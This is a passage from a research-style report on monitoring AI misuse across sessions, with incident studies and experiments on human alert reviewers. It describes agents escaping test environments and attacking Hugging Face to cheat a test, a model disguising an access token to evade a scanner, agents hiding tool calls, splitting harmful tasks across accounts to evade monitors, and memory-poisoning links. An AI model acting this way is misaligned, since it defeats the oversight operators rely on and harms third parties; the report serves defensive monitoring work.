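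Account D's request drops out of the top three when E's arrives, so low-scoring requests about the server cannot trigger a review by number alone. But the second model's decision is still hard, because four of the company's own administrators might have produced the same scores while repairing the server.

### Why clustering is affordable

A million transcripts form about 500 billion pairs. If the monitor has 2,000 clusters and compares each transcript only with the cluster centres, it makes two billion comparisons, which is 250 times fewer than comparing every pair. Each comparison is also simple arithmetic on two lists of numbers, whereas a language model would have to process both texts to judge whether two transcripts belong together.

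In Brown and colleagues' runs, the computation needed to assign a request to a cluster grew in proportion to the number of clusters, as did storage. The monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic, because those requests only had to be scored and assigned to a cluster. Calls to the second model caused most of the longer delays.

### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues simulated a data centre's traffic with either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. The table reports recall over whole harmful tasks and the false positive rate over single conversations.

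| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering, several settings | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The strongest evidence for clustering is in the last two rows. To catch 85% of the harmful tasks, the standard monitor had to flag more than twice as many benign conversations as clustering did.

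The clustering monitor also caught tasks earlier. At its looser setting, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, about a third less than the 37.2 steps for a standard monitor with a recall of 68.3%. The two monitors were not set to the same recall, however, so part of the difference may come from the looser setting.

The same team built the attacks and the monitor, so outsiders might have found attacks that the monitor handles worse. Brown and colleagues tried to address this by having six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. The testers made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs, and the team used the failures this exposed to improve the final design. Brown and colleagues still conclude that the monitor helps with split tasks but does not solve the problem.

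### More sessions helped, but more text did not

In these trials, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. This happened with both split tasks and ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because the testers reused similar wording when they changed accounts.

The flagging rate was higher in conversations with 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of earlier text than in those with less than 2,000, but it did not keep rising beyond that. This suggests that giving a monitor more of one conversation is a poor substitute for evidence from other conversations.

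Part of this result may come from the monitor's instructions, which told the second model that repetition within a session is weaker evidence than matching activity across sessions. A model that followed them would produce roughly this pattern. Presenting the same excerpts once as a single session and once as several would separate the effect of the instructions from the value of the evidence.

One user can also have many sessions. If a developer's agent starts a new session every weekday morning to work on the same security project, the second model receives five session identifiers by Friday and may treat one honest user as five separate sources of suspicion.

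### A million conversations a day

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, a provider with a million benign conversations a day would flag 14,700 of them. If that day's traffic also included ten split tasks, the clustering monitor would catch six or seven and the standard monitor five or six. The clustering monitor would catch about one more task a day with the same number of false flags, and nearly every flag would be false. A team that could review only 100 false flags a day would need a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 150 times lower.

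Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic than in the simulation, where even the harder setting had one harmful conversation for every 100 benign ones.

When attacks become rarer, a clustering monitor's recall can fall, because how it classifies a request depends on what else is in the cluster. As harmless requests multiply, some of them rank among a cluster's most suspicious entries. The recall of a standard monitor with a fixed threshold does not change. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large.

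They suggest filtering the traffic first, so that harmless conversations do not overwhelm the harmful ones. If only 5% of the million conversations concerned computer security, a false positive rate of 1.47% would mean 735 false flags a day. The real rate would probably be higher, because the harmless conversations left after filtering are the ones that most resemble attacks.

### Unrelated users who look coordinated

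Tests on real chat logs give another reason to doubt that the simulated results would hold at a large provider. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, inserted groups of 50 simulated accounts, each group working together to copy a model's abilities, into weeks of real ChatGPT conversations. The monitors compared only what the accounts asked. On 17 weeks of data not used to design them, they caught the simplest campaigns 86% to 100% of the time, with false alarms in about 2% of tests.

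Those 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts under observation. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms rare. Among 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%.

Campaigns are hard to detect because ordinary users also act alike. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if its accounts resemble one another more than the most similar group of ordinary users that week. In every test where ten harmless accounts ran a public set of maths questions to evaluate a model, Khilar's most robust detector flagged the accounts. No threshold could fix this, because the detector was responding to coordination, and these accounts were coordinated.

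In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such errors by computing two embeddings for every request. They trained the first model to place parts of the same harmful aim close together, even when the parts concern different subjects and ordinary embeddings would place them far apart. This training can also group harmless users who have related interests. They left the second model unchanged and used it to check the first, which keeps merely similar requests from being treated as suspicious.

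Without using account data, TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful aims, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. None of the aims in the test set appeared in the training data. Sun and colleagues used the same language models to split both harmless and harmful tasks, so TwinGate could not succeed merely by recognising the style of a split task. Its false positive rate is much lower than that of Brown and colleagues' monitor, but the two studies used different traffic, and TwinGate judged single chat requests rather than agents' conversations. At a rate of 0.2%, a million harmless requests would produce up to 2,000 false flags.

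Comparing the content of requests may be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, as an investigator might after finding a shared payment card, searching for similar content found between 96% and 100% of the whole group. The test used the campaign's true size and thresholds chosen using the correct answers, so an operator should expect to find less. The result still suggests that operators should first look for a few firm links between accounts, then search for similar requests from there.

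### Several people behind one account

One account can also serve many people. A business that builds a product on a provider's model may send all its customers' requests through a single account, so a monitor that joins sessions by account would combine requests from thousands of unrelated people.

In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier, a separate code for each end user. If a user's suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. Without the codes, it may temporarily suspend the whole organisation. The codes depend on the developer's sign-up process, and OpenAI notes that blocking a user works only if the developer stops that user from opening another account.

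Stolen credentials undermine both ways of linking activity by owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An inventory for that account would have mixed the thief's work with the company's. Clustering by content could have separated the two if they concerned different things, but suspending the account would also have cut off the victim.

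### The privacy cost

A monitor that links accounts has to keep some data for later comparison, whereas a per-event monitor can discard each conversation after checking it. Most of the data kept will come from people who have done nothing wrong. In Brown and colleagues' design, the second model reads excerpts from different users side by side. It returns only a score and a decision, a sensible precaution because an explanation shown to one user could reveal what another had written.

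Providers have begun to change their retention rules for this reason. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers on its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, to be kept for at least 30 days, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Some business customers can still temporarily use these models without retention while Anthropic introduces an option for customer-controlled storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that staff cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

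By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have their content left out. For those customers, the existing checks cover each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays in the customer's own storage, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

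This protects the content well, but may make it harder to link accounts that belong to different customers. If two customers' alerts both report a serious cyber risk, that is not enough to determine whether their users are working on the same task. Appeals are also difficult, because OpenAI cannot examine the flagged conversation unless the customer shares it. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems.

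Private information can still leak after names are removed and conversations are grouped. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use Claude. The tool groups similar conversations, and it found automated spam spread across multiple accounts. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the tool with invented medical conversations. An outsider who could add conversations to the system, and who already knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, could learn the person's illness from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases. This share fell as the total number of conversations grew. An outside audit commissioned by Anthropic identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not consider this kind of attacker.

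One of Clio's privacy protections could also hide split tasks. Clio discards clusters with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50, because a summary of a small group reveals more about each member. A harmful task split across six accounts could form such a cluster. A misuse monitor therefore has to keep small clusters and protect them by limiting who can read them.

### Tasks spread over several providers

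If someone sends half of a task to one provider and half to another, neither provider has enough transcripts to reconstruct the task. Isak and Dressman expect such attacks to be more effective than those they tested, because the attacker could give each part to the model least likely to refuse it.

Providers do share some information. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its 2026 investigations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and its disclosure of a 2025 espionage campaign described activity that other companies could look for. But such sharing starts only after one company has recognised the misuse, and a task carefully split across providers may never look suspicious enough for any of them to recognise it.

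Sharing live transcripts would close the gap but greatly reduce users' privacy. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts within one service by payment details, device fingerprints and network addresses, which reveal less about what people write. Two providers could compare the same details for accounts they already suspect. This would miss anyone who used separate cards and devices, and it could wrongly link people who share an office network.

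A company that runs agents from several providers is in a better position, because it can send all their traffic through its own server. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) proposes a correlator on such a server to connect prompt injections that one attacker has sent to separate agents over time. The correlator runs after other tools have checked each session. The company could use it to find a campaign against its own agents, but would have no record of what the same attacker sent to anyone else's agents.

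## Reports from deployed agents: incidents and operators' monitoring

An incident involving a deployed agent becomes public only if someone notices it and decides to report it, so case reports can't be used to calculate a monitor's recall. They can show which signals existed before the harm, who acted on them and how long that took.

### An espionage campaign made of ordinary requests

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

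The attackers' software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences, which gave the model an innocent explanation for the requests. The overall plan stayed in the software, which tracked progress and combined results from many sessions. A monitor that read one task at a time would have found little evidence of an attack.

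According to Anthropic, the activity eventually triggered detection because it was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they identified them, so they found at least some of the links between accounts only after the first alarm.

Two further signals appear only across many requests. At the peak, the agents performed several operations a second. They also took in far more data than they wrote, which is consistent with analyzing stolen files. Anthropic cites both as evidence of how the attackers worked, not as what triggered detection. A company running many coding agents at once might produce similar numbers, so neither signal alone would justify blocking an account.

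This is the clearest public case in which history across sessions would have helped. Outsiders can't tell how much sooner Anthropic would have found the campaign with that history, because it does not give a start date, the number of accounts or a false positive rate. The company has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and is developing earlier detection and new ways to investigate attacks distributed over many agents.

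### Four warnings before OpenAI understood the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal tests, not in a customer product. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to do so. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test by cheating. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes four occasions when OpenAI's staff or tools noticed something.

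| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team observes an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still do not know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool reports systematic probing of the internal network | Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
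| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a shared software server, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual use of internal identities | Responders start stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the first security alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on the warning signs.

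Joining the evidence would have helped here too, because the people who rebuilt the server in July would have had a stronger reason to keep the tests closed if they had also known about the messages from May. But someone would still have had to order the tests stopped. In June, responders had already connected the probing to the test and the message board but let the test continue.

Some of the danger was also apparent from single actions. OpenAI's coding product has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. The tests did not use this mode, but OpenAI later applied it to a set of recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

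OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is weaker evidence, because OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying the incident. An alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it.

### How two companies identified the same intruder

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its detection software uses language models to separate real security signals from routine ones. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and the company disclosed it the following Thursday without knowing whose agents were responsible. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

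To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, since both would submit much the same text. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

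The attacking agent's purpose was hard to infer from its behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's later technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do (Fortune, 2026). A monitor that looks for destructive commands would be poorly suited to detecting such exploration.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that attack, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the same credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's software server. OpenAI needed evidence from both companies to recognise its agents' part in the Hugging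 Face attack, and did so nine days after the break-in began.

### An unapproved answer on a company forum

In March 2026, advice from an AI agent contributed to a data exposure at Meta. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used the agent to analyse it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent posted a reply without permission. When an employee followed the advice, engineers gained access to large amounts of data they were not authorised to see.

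ITPro reports that the data were exposed for over two hours, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* says nearly two hours. Both rely on earlier press reports. Meta confirmed that an incident took place and rated it second-highest on its internal severity scale. Both figures measure how long the data were exposed, not how quickly any monitor raised an alarm.

History across sessions would probably have made little difference. A policy that holds every forum post for approval needs only the proposed call, and it could have stopped the reply if the approver had noticed that the advice was wrong. The harmful step after the post was an employee's action, which would not appear in the agent's trace.

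### An inbox deleted after compaction

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing email in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction.

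Yue noticed the problem herself. A screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. A typed message is not a reliable emergency stop, because it works only if the model follows it.

Goldman (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but one command in the screenshot covers only emails older than 15 February that were not on a list to keep.

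Yue's explanation is plausible, since compaction led to unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But it is her own diagnosis, and she did not consider it complete. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier removed the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but might have missed one.

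The failure happened within one session, so catching it did not require a record of earlier sessions. The harness policy suggested earlier, which holds every deletion for approval and needs to check only one call at a time, would have been enough.

### Links that plant lasting instructions

Businesses now also use memory poisoning, previously seen in experiments, for ordinary marketing. A web link can open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found businesses hiding such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

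Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind while reviewing links in email traffic over 60 days. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was already available.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants saved the instruction or how many users later received a biased recommendation. The effect varied by assistant and changed over time, and some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. Microsoft sells the security software it recommends for finding the links, although it published the search queries for anyone to inspect.

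A per-event tool can find these links. Microsoft's queries look for links to AI assistants that include a prompt with words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". The queries need no history, but they would also flag a harmless link with a prompt for a summary with citations.

The effects are harder to investigate. In a hypothetical example, Microsoft describes a finance chief who clicks a button that saves an instruction in an AI assistant's memory and, weeks later, asks the assistant to recommend a cloud provider. The published queries search a week of events by default and can go back 30 days. A saved instruction can outlast that period, so an investigator may find the memory but not the click that created it. If the assistant stored the source of each memory with it, that record would last as long as the memory.

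### An alert that did not stop the run

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got around the restrictions on its training environment by using a gap in the network controls to reach an outside chatbot. The connection was a violation regardless of what happened earlier, so a per-event tool with access to it could have caught it. But the network filter was also a per-event tool, and it let the connection through. The incident therefore supports using a second, independent check as well as simple rules.

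OpenAI had such a check. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that another model, which monitors training, caught the problem. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, and staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. This caused confusion about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A longer history would not have shortened that delay.

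### Failures missing from the record

Most of these incidents had an obvious symptom, such as a server outage, stolen credentials or a user watching emails disappear. A purchasing agent that gradually spends more on express shipping has no such symptom, so the lack of well-documented public cases of slow drift is weak evidence that drift is rare.

The public record is also biased against per-event tools. When a harness blocks a deletion, there is no incident to report, so the incidents that become public are disproportionately those that existing checks failed to stop. Counting how many of them involved permitted steps would exaggerate how often per-event tools fail.

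Companies also decide what outsiders may examine. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting independent researchers to study the Hugging Face breach. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

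That was too much material for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also omitted a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they note every important omission in the text. They also say that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, which influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

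The investigation did not cover how OpenAI responded to the incident, and the researchers did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for why responders let the test continue in June, which may be the most important question for anyone designing a monitoring programme.

Even the transcripts were imperfect evidence, because agents sometimes disguised their tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive.

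### What OpenAI monitors

OpenAI has published more about its monitoring than about how well it works. Before July 2026, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents, long-running sessions and the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this did not cover every training run or other use of a model with tools. OpenAI had considered the work it monitored the riskiest, but the Hugging Face attack came from a test.

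The newer system works in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. If they detect a possible problem, more powerful automated investigators examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. The check that uses the most computing therefore doesn't run on everything. OpenAI still puts the extra computing at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, with large differences between types of work.

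In August 2026, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools involving models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It applied a stricter rule to Astra, a model it thought might have critical cyberattack abilities, and monitored all of Astra's tool use.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams therefore need a reason to continue, whereas in June the responders had acted as if they needed a reason to stop. Both time limits are targets, and OpenAI did not publish how long these steps have taken in practice.

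### From single actions to whole runs

The behaviour of one internal model gave OpenAI a direct reason to monitor sequences of actions. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and OpenAI paused staff access after it repeatedly got around restrictions. In one case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer detected it, and stated that this was its purpose.

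The scanner checked each action separately, so it did not connect the disguised token with the attempt it had just blocked. OpenAI's replacement monitor reviews the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if it was a false alarm.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. It published no recall or false positive rate. The results are hard to compare with the original runs because the model did not always misbehave in the same way in the replays.

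The judgement of severity is also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run. In another, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. An operator might not call either action minor if the agent were working on a company's live systems.

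OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It had deliberately set the first version of the monitor to intervene readily, and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. The monitor keeps state within a run, which would have helped with the disguised token but is not enough to detect harm that spans sessions.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

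The September incident showed that operators also need a reliable way to act on alerts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

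CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes the stopping system, Control Room. Each research job registers and receives an identifier. Jobs in which models act as agents also need an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough to run. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room rejects further requests.

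Unlike Yue's messages to OpenClaw, this does not depend on the agent or the job obeying an instruction. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking with Control Room at every request. OpenAI says the delay is at most 35 seconds and is trying to reduce it to zero.

The Insider reports that if Control Room fails, it blocks all model requests until it recovers. This safeguard already covered research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

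The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, not when the agent first does something wrong. Under the August targets, up to an hour could pass between the monitor raising a concern and the teams pausing the work. An agent that makes two tool calls a second would make 70 calls in 35 seconds but 7,200 in an hour. Letting the monitor order the stop itself removes most of that delay, but a false alarm then interrupts legitimate work before anyone has checked the alarm.

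Stopping the model's output may not stop the research process, which can continue after it loses access to the model. A program that the agent has already started might therefore keep running. Stopping the output also can't reverse an earlier action, such as a payment.

CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or disclosed how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without that information, outsiders can assess its design but not its reliability or how often it interrupts harmless research.

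### Alert counts from security vendors

A count of alerts doesn't measure how many harmful events occurred. Suppose a security vendor reports that its software flagged 7% of its customers' interactions with agents. The share could be high because agents often behave dangerously, the software's rules are broad, or the customers who installed it do unusually sensitive work.

Readers can infer little about harm from the 7% figure alone, because it would be the same whether half the alerts were real or, as in the earlier base-rate example, fewer than one in 100.

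To distinguish these cases, a vendor would have to investigate a random sample of its alerts and publish the share that were correct. It would also have to investigate a sample of the interactions it did not flag, because any failures it missed would be among them.

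## Studies of the people who review alerts, and the cost of watching

A correct alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's responders had an accurate alert in June 2026 but let the test continue. Experiments on how people handle agents' requests suggest that this weakness is common and that reviewers' responses depend heavily on what they are shown.

### Approving what a monitor has rightly flagged

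In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. For 44 of the participants, a language model reviewed each action first. It let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task (100% recall). The participants still approved 142 of the 308 requests for those seven actions (46%).

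Some of these approvals are hard to call mistakes. Of the 44 participants, 37 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind. Excluding that action, the approval rate is still 40%. Eighteen participants let the agent read their bank transactions, and 16 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. The money and data were invented, so participants had little to lose. The requests also described each action neutrally, without mentioning that it went beyond the task, and including that information might have worked better.

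Another 34 participants had to decide on all 18 actions themselves, and they approved 40% of the same seven. Cutting requests from 18 to ten therefore did not make people noticeably more selective.

The remaining 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. The few "never" rules blocked 31 such actions without anyone having to review them. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so comparisons with the other groups are less secure. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so reviewers' confidence is not evidence that review works.

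### Showing the reviewer what came before

An approval prompt usually describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the purchasing agent's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A vendor's note contains a prompt injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approval prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

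The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
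| User's instructions and a log of all events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Showing them the exact arguments lowered harmful approvals by about 12 percentage points, and adding the user's instructions and the log lowered them by another 11. Linking the events may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the harmful approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked screen than with the plain log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher. The linked screen did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen.

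Half of the requests in this study were harmful. A reviewer who has approved 500 harmless payments in a row will probably read the next request less carefully, so even 24% may be optimistic for real work.

The software that supplied the linked history did better when it blocked actions itself. In 120 attacked runs per agent, it cut the number with a harmful effect from 52 to six for one agent and from 58 to seven for the other. But each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Without its record of earlier events, the software's recall on harm that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 20%. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the clear cases and asking people about those where evidence is missing. This would also give reviewers fewer requests to get used to.

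### Warnings that people can check

In one study, warnings worked best when they interrupted people, but most participants still didn't notice anything wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants do ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had manipulated, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Participants noticed a problem in 8.6% of cases after a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% when an alert interrupted their work because the agent's output was suspicious. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the exact differences are uncertain.

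The alert helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. The share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel task that required comparing itineraries. Some participants who missed the attack said they trusted the system more because of the warnings, which they took as a sign that it was well protected.

More effort does not help if people run the wrong check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found far more defects on some than others. Similarly, the purchasing agent's reviewer could confirm the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number without learning that the account belonged to a thief. A better alert would include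 an instruction to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents, 80 of which involved users who had let the agent act without asking. They accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. By contrast, 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they paid close attention to permission requests. These findings can both be true, since problem reports overrepresent careless users, but people also tend to overstate their own care.

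### What surveys of security teams measured

Companies already employ people to review security alerts, and writers on agents often cite their experience as a warning. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), an article for Tech Policy Press, reports that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. The figure probably comes from *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022), which has the same number and was published by Tines, a company that sells software for automating security work. Tines surveyed 468 analysts at US companies, starting in December 2021. The figure combines the 48% who felt very burned out with the 24% who felt somewhat burned out.

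The same survey only partly supports the idea that alerts are to blame. When asked for their biggest daily challenge, 7.3% of analysts chose too many alerts, which ranked fifth, behind understaffing, manual work, poor visibility and poor processes. False positives ranked second among sources of frustration.

Newer surveys of alert volume also come from vendors. Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat detection, surveyed 1,450 security staff and leaders. Techzine reports that 63% of their alerts went unaddressed, although the daily number of alerts had fallen from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025. Crogl, another vendor, paid for a survey by the Ponemon Institute. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation in that survey had seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day, and they investigated 37%, or about 1,600. If all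 seven work an eight-hour shift and do nothing else, they have roughly two minutes per investigation, which may be enough to read a linked history but not to phone a supplier.

Many alerts are duplicates, so an uninvestigated alert is not necessarily a missed attack. Surveys without an obvious product to sell also put less weight on alert volume. In a survey by the training organisation SANS, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 444 practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, while 69 security leaders most often named a lack of visibility across the company. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reviews research that links burnout to workload, weak support from managers and false positives, but practitioners in one of the studies did not regard false positives as a main problem. An operator that only reduces the number of alerts may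 therefore be disappointed if its reviewers still lack the time and information to judge the rest.

### The cost of storing the record

Shah and Kathrotia cite a measurement of 512 bytes for one logged event. At a thousand events per run, this gives:

512 bytes × 1,000 events = 512,000 bytes, or about half a megabyte per run

An operator with a million runs a day would store about half a terabyte daily, and about 94 terabytes if it kept six months of records. A large company can easily afford that.

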